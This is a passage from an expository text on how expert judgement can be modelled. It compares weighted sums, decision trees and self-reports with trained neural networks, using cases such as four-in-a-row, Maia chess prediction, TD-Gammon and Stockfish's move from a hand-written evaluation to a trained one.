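Even rules that give different answers can be hard to tell apart. In the ellipse task in Dawes's table, the experimenters scored each ellipse by multiplying its size, shape and shade of grey in pairs and adding the three products. A plain sum of the three properties correlated 0.97 with that score. If a person had learned the true rule perfectly, a researcher who looked only at the fit would probably have concluded that the person was just adding the properties.

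Gigerenzer and his colleagues favour a different description of expert judgement, the *fast-and-frugal tree*, which asks a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and can reach a decision after any of them. A well-known example, by the doctors Lee Green and David Mehr, helps doctors decide whether to send a patient with a suspected heart attack to the coronary care unit or to an ordinary bed. If the heart trace shows a particular change, the patient goes to coronary care. If it doesn't, the doctor asks whether chest pain is the main complaint. If it isn't, the patient gets an ordinary bed. If it is, the doctor checks for several other warning signs, and any one of them is enough for coronary care.

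A weighted sum can make the same decisions if the change in the heart trace counts for 4 points, chest pain for 2 and another warning sign for 1, and everyone with at least 3 points goes to coronary care.

| Change in heart trace | Chest pain | Other warning sign | Points | Tree and sum both choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes or no | 4 to 7 | Coronary care |
| No | No | Yes or no | 0 or 1 | Ordinary bed |
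| No | Yes | No | 2 | Ordinary bed |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 | Coronary care |

The tree often stops after one question, while the sum always uses all three answers. But both give the same decision for every possible patient, so researchers could not tell from admission records, however many they had, which one a doctor was using. They would need other evidence, such as which facts the doctor looked up or whether decisions came faster when the first answer was enough to decide.

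The choice is no easier with real doctors. In *Fast and Frugal versus Regression Models of Human Judgement*, Dhami and Harries (2001) found that a weighted formula and a simple heuristic of this kind fitted doctors' judgements equally well. They preferred the heuristic because it was easier to explain to doctors and more psychologically plausible. Ease of explanation is a good practical reason, but it isn't evidence of how the doctors made their judgements. A better fit would not settle that question either, even if it came from a neural network trained to predict people's choices.

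### What experts say about their own rules

The doctors' own accounts of which cues they used did not match either model. Hoffman had found similar disagreements when he asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each had mattered, a test that researchers now also give to language models. Two of his judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then rated them again several days later so that he could allow for inconsistency. A weighted sum accounted for virtually everything predictable in the first judge's ratings but missed about 18 per cent of the variance in the second's. Yet the first judge described their own weighting less accurately. Their points differed markedly from the fitted weights on three of the nine cues, while the second judge's points agreed well with the fitted weights.

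Hoffman's "Psychologist D" rated how sociable people were from eight personality scores. He said he looked for patterns. For instance, two of the scores mattered only as a pair, and only when both were very high or very low. Researchers turned his account into a formula that multiplied the paired scores and gave more weight to extreme values. Its results had a correlation of 0.88 with his ratings, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman suggested that "one likes to think of himself as being more complex than he actually is". That may be true of D, but multiplying two scores is a crude translation of what he said. A sum can also fit well when the real rule involves products, as the ellipses show.

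Stated and fitted weights can disagree because the fitted ones are uncertain. If two cues usually rise and fall together, many sets of weights will reproduce the verdicts almost equally well. The disagreement can also depend on how researchers ask people about their weights. In 1989 the psychologists Reilly and Doherty reported that people who were poor at stating their weights could often pick out their own fitted weights from a list that included other people's. These people evidently had some insight into their judgements that they could not express as numbers.

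The best-known argument against such insight is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgements by thinking of a plausible cause, as an outsider would, rather than by observing their own thinking.

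In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied that some of these experiments asked people about causes they had no way to notice. The effect of position can be seen only by comparing many shoppers, and each shopper made just one choice. A shopper who examined the stockings from left to right and slightly preferred the last pair might truthfully say that it had felt the softest.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they work, but may have to guess if asked later why they did something. On this view, dividing 100 points among the cues after judging a hundred cases is a poor way to describe a judgement, and thinking aloud during each case is better. But thinking aloud cannot reveal a cue that the expert never consciously notices.

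Experts' rules can also be tested against rules that a program finds in examples. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky did this in 1980 for fifteen soybean diseases. They described each plant by 35 features, such as the condition of its leaves and the colour of sores on its stem. They interviewed a plant pathologist to get one set of rules. To get the other, they gave a program called AQ11 the features and diagnoses of 290 plants, and it searched for combinations of features that were present in plants with one disease and absent in the rest. The program's rules ranked the correct disease first for nearly 98 per cent of 340 other plants, compared with about 72 per cent for the expert's rules.

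Unlike a set of weights, AQ11's rules are easy to read. For example, a rule might be that a plant with normal leaves and brown sores on the stem below the soil line has a particular kind of root rot. As with chick sexing, the clearest rule could come from a source other than the expert. The comparison was uneven, however, because the program could check its rules against 290 diagnosed plants, while the expert's rules came from interviews. AQ11 also relied on people to choose the features and record them for every plant, the part of the work Dawes thought experts do best.

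## Predicting players' moves: explicit models against trained networks

Any formula fitted to an expert's judgements, like Goldberg's weighted sums for clinicians, gets some of them wrong. Showing the expert the same cases twice helps to tell whether these errors come from the expert's random slips or from a rule that the formula lacks, but in a large collection of games most positions occur only once. Researchers can instead train a neural network to predict the same judgements from the same information. If the network predicts them better, the formula has missed a pattern in the judgements.

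The network's score then serves as a yardstick. The share of it that an explicit model reaches is the model's *completeness*:

completeness = (explicit model − chance) / (network − chance)

Each term is a score on the same cases, such as the percentage of moves predicted correctly, and chance is the score from guessing at random. Suppose players in an invented game always have ten legal moves, so a random guess is right 10 per cent of the time. If a hand-written rule predicts 40 per cent of their moves and a network predicts 50 per cent, the rule's completeness is (40 − 10) / (50 − 10), or 75 per cent. The rule is wrong about most moves, but it achieves three-quarters of the network's improvement over chance.

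The true share may be smaller, because the network's score is only a lower bound on how predictable the players are. A network that was bigger, trained on more games or given more information might do better. In chess, *Otter* (2026) reports that a network that saw only the current position predicted 47.6 per cent of players' moves, while the full version, which also used the clock and the course of the game, predicted 55.2 per cent. If a better predictor reached 70 per cent in the invented game, the rule's completeness would fall to 50 per cent. No predictor will reach 100 per cent, because even the same player does not always choose the same move in the same position, as *Maia-2* (2024) points out.

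### A model of four-in-a-row

Chess players have proved hard to predict with explicit models, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are quick to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, and playing it well requires thinking ahead.

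Their model judges a position by counting patterns that lead towards a win, such as three in a row. It combines the counts in a weighted sum, along with a preference for the centre of the board. Unlike the formulas in the clinical studies, the model also looks ahead. In one of the paper's examples, Black has two candidate moves, valued at 2.3 and 1.8. The model first examines White's replies to the higher-valued move. One reply lowers the value to 0.3, and because White would presumably choose it, 0.3 becomes the new value of Black's move. The other move now has the higher value, so the model examines it next.

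Three other features make the model err as people do. Before each move, it ignores some of the patterns at random, which represents lapses of attention. It adds random noise to its evaluations. It also drops unpromising moves without examining them further, so it can miss a win that starts with a bad-looking move.

The researchers fitted the model's weights and other settings separately to each of 40 people, who played one another without a time limit. The model predicted 40.8 per cent of the moves not used in the fitting. It did better than an "oracle" that chose at random among the objectively correct moves, so it must have captured some of the players' own preferences as well as what good play requires. Of 22 alternative versions, those without the pattern count, the look-ahead or the lapses of attention did clearly worse.

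The model also passed some tests of whether it describes how people choose their moves. Although the researchers fitted it to moves alone, the size of its search predicted how long people thought about each position, with an average correlation of 0.35. In an experiment with ten players, the squares included in its search resembled the squares the players looked at, with a correlation of 0.54. These correlations are moderate, but a formula that only reproduced the choices would not be expected to predict thinking times or eye movements. In a memory experiment, stronger players were better specifically at rebuilding the patterns that the model counts, much as Chase and Simon's master was better at rebuilding familiar groups of chess pieces.

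### What improves with practice

Van Opheusden and colleagues used the model to study which part of a player's judgement changes with skill. Thirty people played computer opponents in five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. The researchers attributed 46 of those points to overlooking fewer patterns and 36 to looking further ahead. The weights did not improve, and if anything became slightly worse. On this account, the players already had roughly the right rules in the first session and learned to apply them more reliably and further ahead.

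In a sample of 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a phone app, the weights did improve, along with attention and look-ahead. These players had started with worse weights than the laboratory volunteers, so they had more to learn. Van Opheusden and colleagues suspect that learning what to look for matters more in chess than in four-in-a-row, because many useful chess patterns are far from obvious. Four-in-a-row may therefore be unusually easy to describe, as chick sexing was.

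The model's estimates of how far people look ahead should be treated with caution. It fits best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players say they manage. This is partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and a version that stops sooner gives lower estimates. The estimated depth did rise when players had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, as it should if it measures thinking, but they played no better. In the model, the deeper search didn't help because players also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which is a possible but convenient explanation.

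Predicting a beginner's moves may require a different model. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* represents an experienced player with a model closely related to this one, which searches about five moves deep. It compares that model with an "Intuitive Gamer" that has a simpler evaluation and a shallower search.

### What the network found

The app also supplied enough data to train a network. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, used almost 11 million games by 1.2 million people. They trained 25 networks of different sizes, and stopped adding layers and units when this no longer improved the predictions. Each network received only the positions of the pieces. They fitted the explicit model to the same games.

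On games not used to fit either model, the largest network predicted 41.7 per cent of the players' moves and the explicit model 34.9 per cent. The players always moved first, so they had 36 open squares at the start and 22 by their eighth move, around the end of an average game. A random guess would therefore be right about 4 per cent of the time, which puts the explicit model's completeness, its share of the network's improvement over chance, at roughly 82 per cent. The explicit model was less accurate than in the laboratory partly, no doubt, because it now used the same weights for every player. The network also had no information about who was playing. Since players differ in how they weigh the patterns, their moves are probably more predictable than the network's score suggests.

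Kuperwajs and colleagues also used the network to find out what the model lacked. In the test games, the model's most probable move differed from the player's about 2.7 million times, and many of these differences were human blunders. Comparing the model with the network filters out much of this noise, because the network has learned from many similar positions what people tend to play. The researchers therefore sorted positions by how much the model's probabilities differed from the network's, inspected the largest differences by eye and grouped the positions that seemed alike. They found three patterns and added them to the model one after another.

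The first was a preference for the corners on the opening move, especially the upper left one. It has no strategic purpose, and adding it improved the predictions only a little.

The second was more important. When the opponent was about to win, the model often carried on with an attack elsewhere, while people usually blocked. The model could look ahead far enough to see the danger, but it gave the blocking move such a low value that it discarded the move before looking ahead. The mistake came from the way the pattern weights and the search worked together, not from either alone, and it would have been very hard to spot by reading the model's rules. Kuperwajs and colleagues corrected it by giving extra weight to immediate threats.

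The third pattern was that players tended to build or block rows that could never become four, for example because they ran into the edge of the board. Adding these "phantom" patterns improved predictions in the positions that had suggested them but made predictions slightly worse overall. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence that people use these patterns, although a different version of the idea might still work.

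Together, the successful additions closed only about a tenth of the gap between the original model and the network, measured by the probability each gave to people's moves. The rest of the gap may come from many small habits rather than one missing rule. The researchers noticed another habit but did not add it to the model: when a game starts away from the centre, people tend to keep playing near the existing pieces, while the model returns to the centre.

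### Predicting human chess moves

For chess, the networks are much further advanced than the explicit models. The Maia networks learn from games on the website Lichess to predict what a player of a given rating will do, including the mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the first ones, which used the design of a network trained to win but learned to predict human moves and did not look ahead. They correctly predicted between 46 and 52 per cent of moves, depending on the ratings of the players they were trained and tested on.

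In the same study, chess engines built to win rather than to imitate people matched at most 46 per cent of human moves. Much of Maia's success must therefore come from moves that are good in themselves, such as recapturing a piece. This also weakens the measure of completeness, because a model can easily beat random guessing at chess by playing sensibly, without capturing anything special about human judgement. The oracle in the four-in-a-row study is a better comparison for testing whether a model captures that judgement.

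Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe the latest version, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. They used 884,049 positions from blitz games to compare it with earlier networks. One of these was Allie, a much larger network that predicts each move from the sequence of moves so far, as a language model predicts words. The comparison left out opening moves, which a network can memorise, and moves made after a player had dropped below 30 seconds on the clock.

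| Network | Size (millions of weights) | Uses earlier moves? | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, version closest to the player's rating | 92 | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 | No | 52.0% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 | Yes | 55.4% |
| Allie, with look-ahead | 355 | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 | Yes | 57.1% |

Some of Maia-3's lead over Maia-2 probably comes from receiving the preceding positions as input, since they can reveal a player's plan. Its design also matters, since it outperforms Allie with less than a quarter of the weights. Allie's look-ahead added only 0.2 percentage points to its accuracy, but people may still calculate a good deal, because a network trained on millions of human moves can learn which moves people usually reach by calculation without repeating the calculation.

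Stronger players are mostly easier to predict. In *Matilda* (2026), the largest Maia-3 model predicted 52 per cent of moves in rapid games by players rated 900 to 1200, 61 per cent by those rated 2500 to 2800, and 58 per cent by those rated higher. Kuperwajs and colleagues saw a similar rise with skill in four-in-a-row, and thought this was because weaker players make more random mistakes. If experts' intuition were erratic, their moves should be harder to predict.

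Maia's scores give the denominator of the completeness fraction for chess, but no explicit model provides a comparable numerator. CHUMP improved with training at choosing the moves masters had played, but it was never given a test like Maia's. So there is now a good estimate of how predictable human chess judgement is, but how much of it someone could write down as rules is still unknown.

### Turning up the skill in Maia-3

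Maia-3 takes the player's rating as an input, so the same network can imitate weak or strong players without any change to its weights. Litman (2026) used this in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* to look for what changes inside the network as the rating rises.

The version Litman studied has eight layers, each with sixteen *attention heads*, small units that pass information between squares. He switched off each head in turn and measured how much this changed the network's score for a particular move. He then calculated the average layer, giving more weight to heads with larger effects. If switching off heads in layer 2 changed the score by a total of 1, and in layer 6 by a total of 3, the average would be (2 × 1 + 6 × 3) / 4, or layer 5.

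He started with forks, moves in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. As he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the average for knight forks moved 0.88 layers deeper. For pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved a little over half a layer. The shift appeared at every step of 100 rating points. The average also moved deeper for quiet moves that attacked nothing and for blunders. Blunders became less probable as the rating rose, so the shift cannot be a side effect of the network assigning a move a higher probability.

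One head in an early layer had about the same effect on forks at every rating. At the top rating, two later heads had four to eight times as much effect on knight forks as they did at the bottom rating, and together accounted for 30 per cent of the total. One of the two mostly connects squares that a knight could fork. Litman tentatively suggests that the early head does something simple that players of every strength need, such as finding valuable pieces, while the later heads do more specialised work that the network uses mainly when it imitates strong players.

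He compares this with van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that people look further ahead as they improve. The resemblance may be superficial, because a layer of the network is not a move of look-ahead. If it were, a longer calculation should need more depth, but the shift was no larger for three-move checkmates than for one-move checkmates. The psychologist Tom Griffiths had suggested to him that a skilled network might do the opposite, and recognise forks early so that later layers could use them.

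Litman's preprint covers one size of Maia-3 in detail, though he reports that early results with two other sizes agree. Switching heads off is an intervention, so it shows which parts of the network cause it to favour a move. It does not yet give a rule that a chess player could read. It also shows only how the network imitates strong players, who may choose their moves in some other way.

### Letting a program write the model

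Kuperwajs and colleagues had to inspect positions by eye and write each new rule themselves. A language model can now do much of this work. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro, Tomasev and colleagues used a language model to write and revise short programs that predicted how humans and two other species learn from rewards. A selection process kept the better programs as starting points for further revision. For each species, the search found a program that outperformed the best model scientists had written by hand.

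*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) reports that these programs did not match neural networks. In it, many of the same researchers set out to close that gap. They used five datasets in which people, monkeys, rats and fruit flies chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. They first searched for the most accurate program, regardless of length. On average, it predicted choices as well as a neural network, although the network was 0.9 percentage points ahead on the human data.

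The most accurate programs were ordinary code, with comments and sensible names, but they were so long and repetitive that they explained little. The researchers ran a second search for simpler programs that kept a set share of the best program's advantage over the hand-written model. The researchers estimated how hard a program was to understand from the number of variables and operations in it.

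| Share of the advantage a program had to keep | Effort to understand, compared with the most accurate program | How readable the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | Often not fully understandable |
| 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| 50% | 10% | Readily understandable |

So a short, clear program could keep half of the improvement, but each further gain in accuracy made the program much less clear. The programs in the last row were simpler, on average, than the hand-written models they beat. In these tasks, people and animals made simple choices between a few options, and the trade-off could well be worse in chess or medicine.

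A readable program can also yield a testable prediction. In the human task, people pressed one of four keys and won between 1 and 100 points. In standard models, people adjust their estimate of a key's value gradually after each reward. In the new programs, the latest reward replaces the old value, while the values of the other keys drift towards the recent average. If people learn this way, a high reward should make them repeat their last choice, but high rewards further back should make them more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this odd pattern in the data and found it, though they still regard the programs only as hypotheses about how the brain works.

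Predicting behaviour in a different task is a harder test. *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* describes formulas extracted from networks that had learned how people gather information. The formulas predicted choices in a separate gambling task better than a standard formula did. Another approach is to make the network small enough to understand. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) found that networks with one to four units often predicted choices as well as much larger networks did.

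In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained a large language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, so that one network could predict behaviour in all of them. It generally predicted the choices of new participants better than the models that psychologists had designed for each task.

Critics doubt that this amounts to a theory of the mind. Kasenberg and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Centaur, examine the limits of prediction as explanation in *Not Even Wrong* (2025). They object that large models of this kind make prediction the main goal, and they call the hope of understanding such a model by examining its insides "somewhat speculative". The criticism is fair if Centaur is meant to explain how people choose, but it matters less if psychologists use Centaur to measure how much a hand-written model misses in each of many experiments.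 They would still have to find out what is missing.

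## Game programs: hand-written evaluation replaced by trained evaluation

Chess and backgammon programmers tried to write down expert judgement because they needed programs that would win. For decades they worked with strong players on the *evaluation function*, which scores how good a position is. Two versions of a program can play each other thousands of times, so programmers can measure how well it plays with a hand-written formula and how that changes when a trained network replaces the formula.

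### A sum of named features

Most hand-written evaluations are weighted sums, like Goldberg's models of clinicians, but a programmer chooses the weights. For each feature, the program subtracts Black's count from White's and multiplies the difference by the feature's weight, then adds up the results. In this invented position, the two sides have the same pieces apart from one pawn, and the score is in pawns.

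| Feature | White | Black | Weight | Adds to White's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | 6 | 5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Rooks on open files | 1 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Doubled pawns | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Pawns missing in front of the king | 2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| **Total** | | | | **+0.2** |

Anyone can read the reasons for this verdict: White has an extra pawn, but an exposed king nearly cancels it out.

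If the players now exchange queens, none of the four counts changes, so the score stays at +0.2. But White's king is much safer without a queen to attack it, and the extra pawn matters more because White may be able to turn it into a new queen. The programmer can fix this by making the weights depend on how many pieces are left. If each missing pawn in front of the king lowers the score by 0.4 in the opening and by nothing in the endgame, it lowers the score by 0.2 halfway between, and White's score rises to +0.6. Programmers call this *tapered evaluation*, and the Chessprogramming wiki lists it among the parts of the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

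Another exception arises when each side has only one bishop left and the two bishops move on squares of opposite colours. An extra pawn often isn't enough to win then, because the defender can block it on a square that the attacking bishop can't reach. The formula needs another rule for this case, and that rule has exceptions of its own. A formula with 20 features has 20 weights, but the features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Only a minority of these combinations need a correction, but the programmer has to find them.

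*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a position in which even whether a feature helps or hurts a player depends on the rest of the board. The position comes from a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program whose network learned from games it played against itself. Leela, as Black, could trap a white rook that had White's own pawn behind it. A network of the same type gave Black a 40 per cent chance of winning. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn, Black's chance fell to 17 per cent, because the rook could no longer be trapped. The formula above always counts the removal of a white pawn as a one-point gain for Black.

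### Backgammon: copying experts or learning alone

In backgammon, two players race their checkers in opposite directions around a track of 24 points, moving according to the dice. A player can hit a checker that stands alone on a point and send it back to the start. Two or more checkers together are safe and block the opponent. There are 21 possible rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). A program therefore faces several hundred possibilities for each turn it looks ahead, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. The computers of the time could not look far ahead, so a program's strength depended almost entirely on its evaluation.

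The best hand-written backgammon program was Hans Berliner's BKG. Like chess programmers, Berliner had to deal with features whose value changes during the game. If a program switches from one formula to another, the score can jump at the boundary, and the program may play a bad move to stay on the side with the higher score. Berliner smoothed the transitions, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, and in 1979 BKG beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by 7 points to 1. Berliner said the win was largely due to lucky dice.

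Gerald Tesauro of IBM tried two ways of training a neural network to evaluate backgammon moves. His first program, Neurogammon, learned to copy the moves in a collection of expert games. Its inputs were the number of checkers on each point and some hand-made features representing experts' concepts. Neurogammon won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad but played only at what Tesauro calls a strong intermediate level. It remained weaker than the experts it copied, unlike Goldberg's models, which had outdone the clinicians they copied. Perhaps this is because the backgammon experts had a great deal of skill that a consistent formula could miss, while the clinicians had little.

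The second program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. The letters stand for *temporal difference*, because the program learns from the difference between two successive estimates. Let V(s) be its estimate of White's chance of winning from position s, and let s′ be the position after the next move. If the game is not yet over, the simplest version of the rule is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

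The arrow means the value on the right replaces the old V(s), and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose the program estimates White's chance of winning at 0.50 and then, after Black's next move, at 0.60. With α at 0.1, the new estimate for the first position is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50), or 0.51. If the move ends the game, the rule uses the actual result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, in place of V(s′). At first, the estimates are random and only these results contain information. The results correct the estimates for positions near the end of the game, and in later games those estimates correct the ones for earlier positions.

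There are more than 10²⁰ backgammon positions, far too many to keep a separate estimate for each. TD-Gammon instead adjusts the weights of its network, making the largest changes to those that most affect the estimate. Suppose a simpler evaluator has only two features, with values 2 and 1 in position s. With the same error of 0.10 and the same α, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.02 and the second by 0.01. The estimate for s rises by 0.05, and so does the estimate for every other position with the same feature values, including positions that never came up in training.

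TD-Gammon passes part of each correction back to earlier positions in the same game, with smaller shares for positions further back. It also estimates the chances of four outcomes instead of one, because some wins count double.

The program evaluates the position after each legal move and chooses the move that leads to the best position for the player whose turn it is. It played very badly at first, and games could last several thousand moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. After a few thousand games, it had learned to hit the opponent's checkers, avoid leaving its own exposed and occupy useful points. Tesauro found that a weighted sum of the raw board could express all of these strategies. So the network first learned something close to what a programmer might have written, which was enough to beat a typical human beginner.

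Judgements that depend on context took tens of thousands of games to learn. Early in a game, for example, holding the 7 point, just outside a player's home area, is good because it blocks the opponent and gives the player's other checkers a safe place to land. Once those checkers are home, the ones on the 7 point are a liability. A programmer would have to add this kind of exception by hand.

### How well TD-Gammon played

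The version of TD-Gammon that received only the raw board became about as good as Neurogammon after 200,000 games, without expert moves or hand-made features. *Temporal Difference Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Tesauro, 1992) gives a fairer comparison, between networks of similar design. It reports that self-taught networks without built-in knowledge beat those trained on a massive set of expert data. The self-taught network improved further when Tesauro gave it Neurogammon's hand-made features. All the versions he matched against leading players had these features, so the strongest TD-Gammon still relied on some written expertise.

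Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played against the program, estimated how many points per game different programs would lose against world-class players.

| Program | Where its evaluation came from | Points lost per game |
|---|---|---|
| BKG | Written by hand | 0.3–0.4 |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | Self-play, with hand-made features | 0.2–0.25 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | More self-play, with a short look-ahead | A few hundredths |

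The first version lost 13 points over 51 games against strong players, in line with the estimate. Version 2.1 lost to Robertie by a single point over 40 games. A double-value win in a game with doubled stakes is worth four points, so one game could have reversed that result, and the match is weak evidence of which was better. Expert analysis of the program's moves also supported a high rating. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, analysed dozens of its games and concluded that its positional judgement was "far better than mine". He thought people still did better in technical positions, where they could work out the right play.

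The later versions also look ahead, so their strength is hard to credit to evaluation alone. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that without look-ahead the program's judgement rivals that of human experts, and with a shallow look-ahead it surpasses the best players.

### The openings that experts changed

TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For thirty years, nearly all of them had opened a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by *slotting*, using the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. The opponent may hit that checker, but if not, the player soon gets a strong position. TD-Gammon rated *splitting* higher, using the 1 to move one of the two checkers at the far end of the board from the 24 point to the 23 point. After Robertie published its analysis in 1992, a few leading players tried splitting and did well in tournaments. Tesauro reports that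 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play by 1995.

TD-Gammon's moves also differed from experts' in more complicated positions. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, the top-rated player, Joe Sylvester, rolled a double 4 and made a move that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose a different move, which seemed wrong because it gave up the defensive point that experts preferred. The program's analysis rated its own move better by nearly a tenth of a point. Experts concluded that they had undervalued the other defensive point.

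This analysis is a *rollout*, in which the program plays each alternative to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the results. The method is partly circular because the program being judged plays both sides. However, the results come from finished games, not from the program's estimate of the starting position, and Tesauro says rollouts by much weaker programs had proved reliable in most normal positions. The tournament results for the split are also independent of the program, although stronger players may have adopted the split first.

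Neurogammon could hardly have made this discovery, because it learned to copy experts. If the experts in its training games slotted, it would learn to slot too. A formula that perfectly fitted those experts' choices would contain the same mistake.

Tesauro found that TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is more than the difference between many good and bad moves. It still chose well because alternative moves lead to similar positions, so the errors are also similar and cancel out when the positions are compared. If it values a position worth 0.30 at 0.42 and one worth 0.25 at 0.37, it still ranks them correctly. The same may be true of people. The chess players who judged positions after five seconds were often wrong about the size of an advantage, but they might have been much better at comparing two similar positions.

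Backgammon also suits this way of learning. The dice lead the program into varied positions even when it plays badly, and a small change to a position usually makes only a small difference to the chance of winning. Tesauro expected chess to be harder because the value of a chess piece depends more on where the other pieces are. For years, the strongest chess programs kept their hand-written evaluations and made up for the errors by searching further ahead.

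### Stockfish changes its evaluation

Stockfish kept the same basic search method when its evaluation changed, so it shows fairly directly what a trained evaluation adds. Its search, *alpha-beta*, looks through possible moves and replies, skipping any line that cannot affect the final choice. The program evaluates the position at the end of each line. Until 2020, it did this with a formula that experts had written and volunteers had tuned by playing large numbers of test games.

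On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network as an alternative to the hand-written evaluation. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, published by Stockfish, explains that the network takes basic information about the position as input instead of chess concepts. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the letters reversed. Most of the board stays the same after a move, so the program recalculates only the affected part of the network. The network is therefore fast enough to run millions of times a second on an ordinary processor.

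The developers played the new version against the old one under two sets of conditions.

| Test | Games | Network won | Hand-written formula won | Drawn | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move, one processor thread | 60,000 | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 92.8 |
| 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move, eight threads | 40,000 | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 89.5 |

A gain of 92.8 points means the new version scored 63 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. The network was slower than the formula, and Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that Stockfish examined only about half as many positions per second with it. Its better evaluation must therefore have been worth more than 90 points, since it also made up for the lost search.

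Later the same day, *NNUE evaluation threshold* (MJZ1977, 2020) restricted the network to positions where the two sides had roughly equal material. The formula evaluated the other positions because it was faster. Stockfish used both for almost three years, though its developers no longer worked on the formula.

Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation from the development version on 11 July 2023, the date of the build *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023). In a note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they called the formula "probably the best of its class" but said that it no longer mattered to the program's strength. It made up about a quarter of the code, but by then the program used it only in nearly decided positions. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the program by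 about two Elo points. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first official version without it. That version also added a second, smaller trained network to evaluate easily decided positions, which had been the formula's last remaining use.

Recent papers do not always make this change clear. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) classes Stockfish as a "classical" engine along with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, although it adds that recent versions of Stockfish use neural networks to evaluate positions. Stockfish's search is still classical, so the label is misleading only about its evaluation.

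The developers had hoped the old code might supply useful extra inputs for the network, but it never did. In TD-Gammon, hand-made features had clearly helped. TD-Gammon's network was tiny, with 40 units between input and output in the best raw-board version, and it learned from far fewer positions. Experts' concepts may be most useful to an evaluator with too little capacity or training to learn equivalents. That would explain why hand-written features helped in only one of the two programs, though two programs for different games can't prove it.

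The 2020 figure of about 90 Elo points is a fairer estimate of what changed when the network replaced the formula than the later figure of about 250. The later figure comes from the Stockfish wiki, as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, and measures how much weaker the formula was by the end, when it would have scored about 19 per cent against the network. By then the networks had improved further, partly through work with the Leela team that Stockfish credits in its announcement of version 14, while nobody was improving the formula.

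Some users regretted losing the hand-written evaluation. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a forum discussion that Soszynski (2023) began, one programmer pointed out that its terms matched ideas in strategy books. A player could switch a term off, or compare the two evaluations to see where the network departed from ordinary chess advice. He described the network as a sum of thousands of unknown factors, but it is harder to understand than a sum because each factor's contribution depends on the others.

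He also claimed that the formula, though weaker than the network, was better than any human. Another contributor to *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* estimated informally that Stockfish with only the formula was still among the top 14 or 15 programs. The formula relied on an enormous search, which often needs only a rough judgement at the end of each line. A program can therefore beat every human without containing anything like a master's intuition, so researchers have to test an evaluation without search to find out how much skill it holds.

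### Playing without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a large network to evaluate chess moves. They took 10 million human games from Lichess, with about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position and estimated the player's chance of winning after it. This gave 15.3 billion examples, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years to produce.

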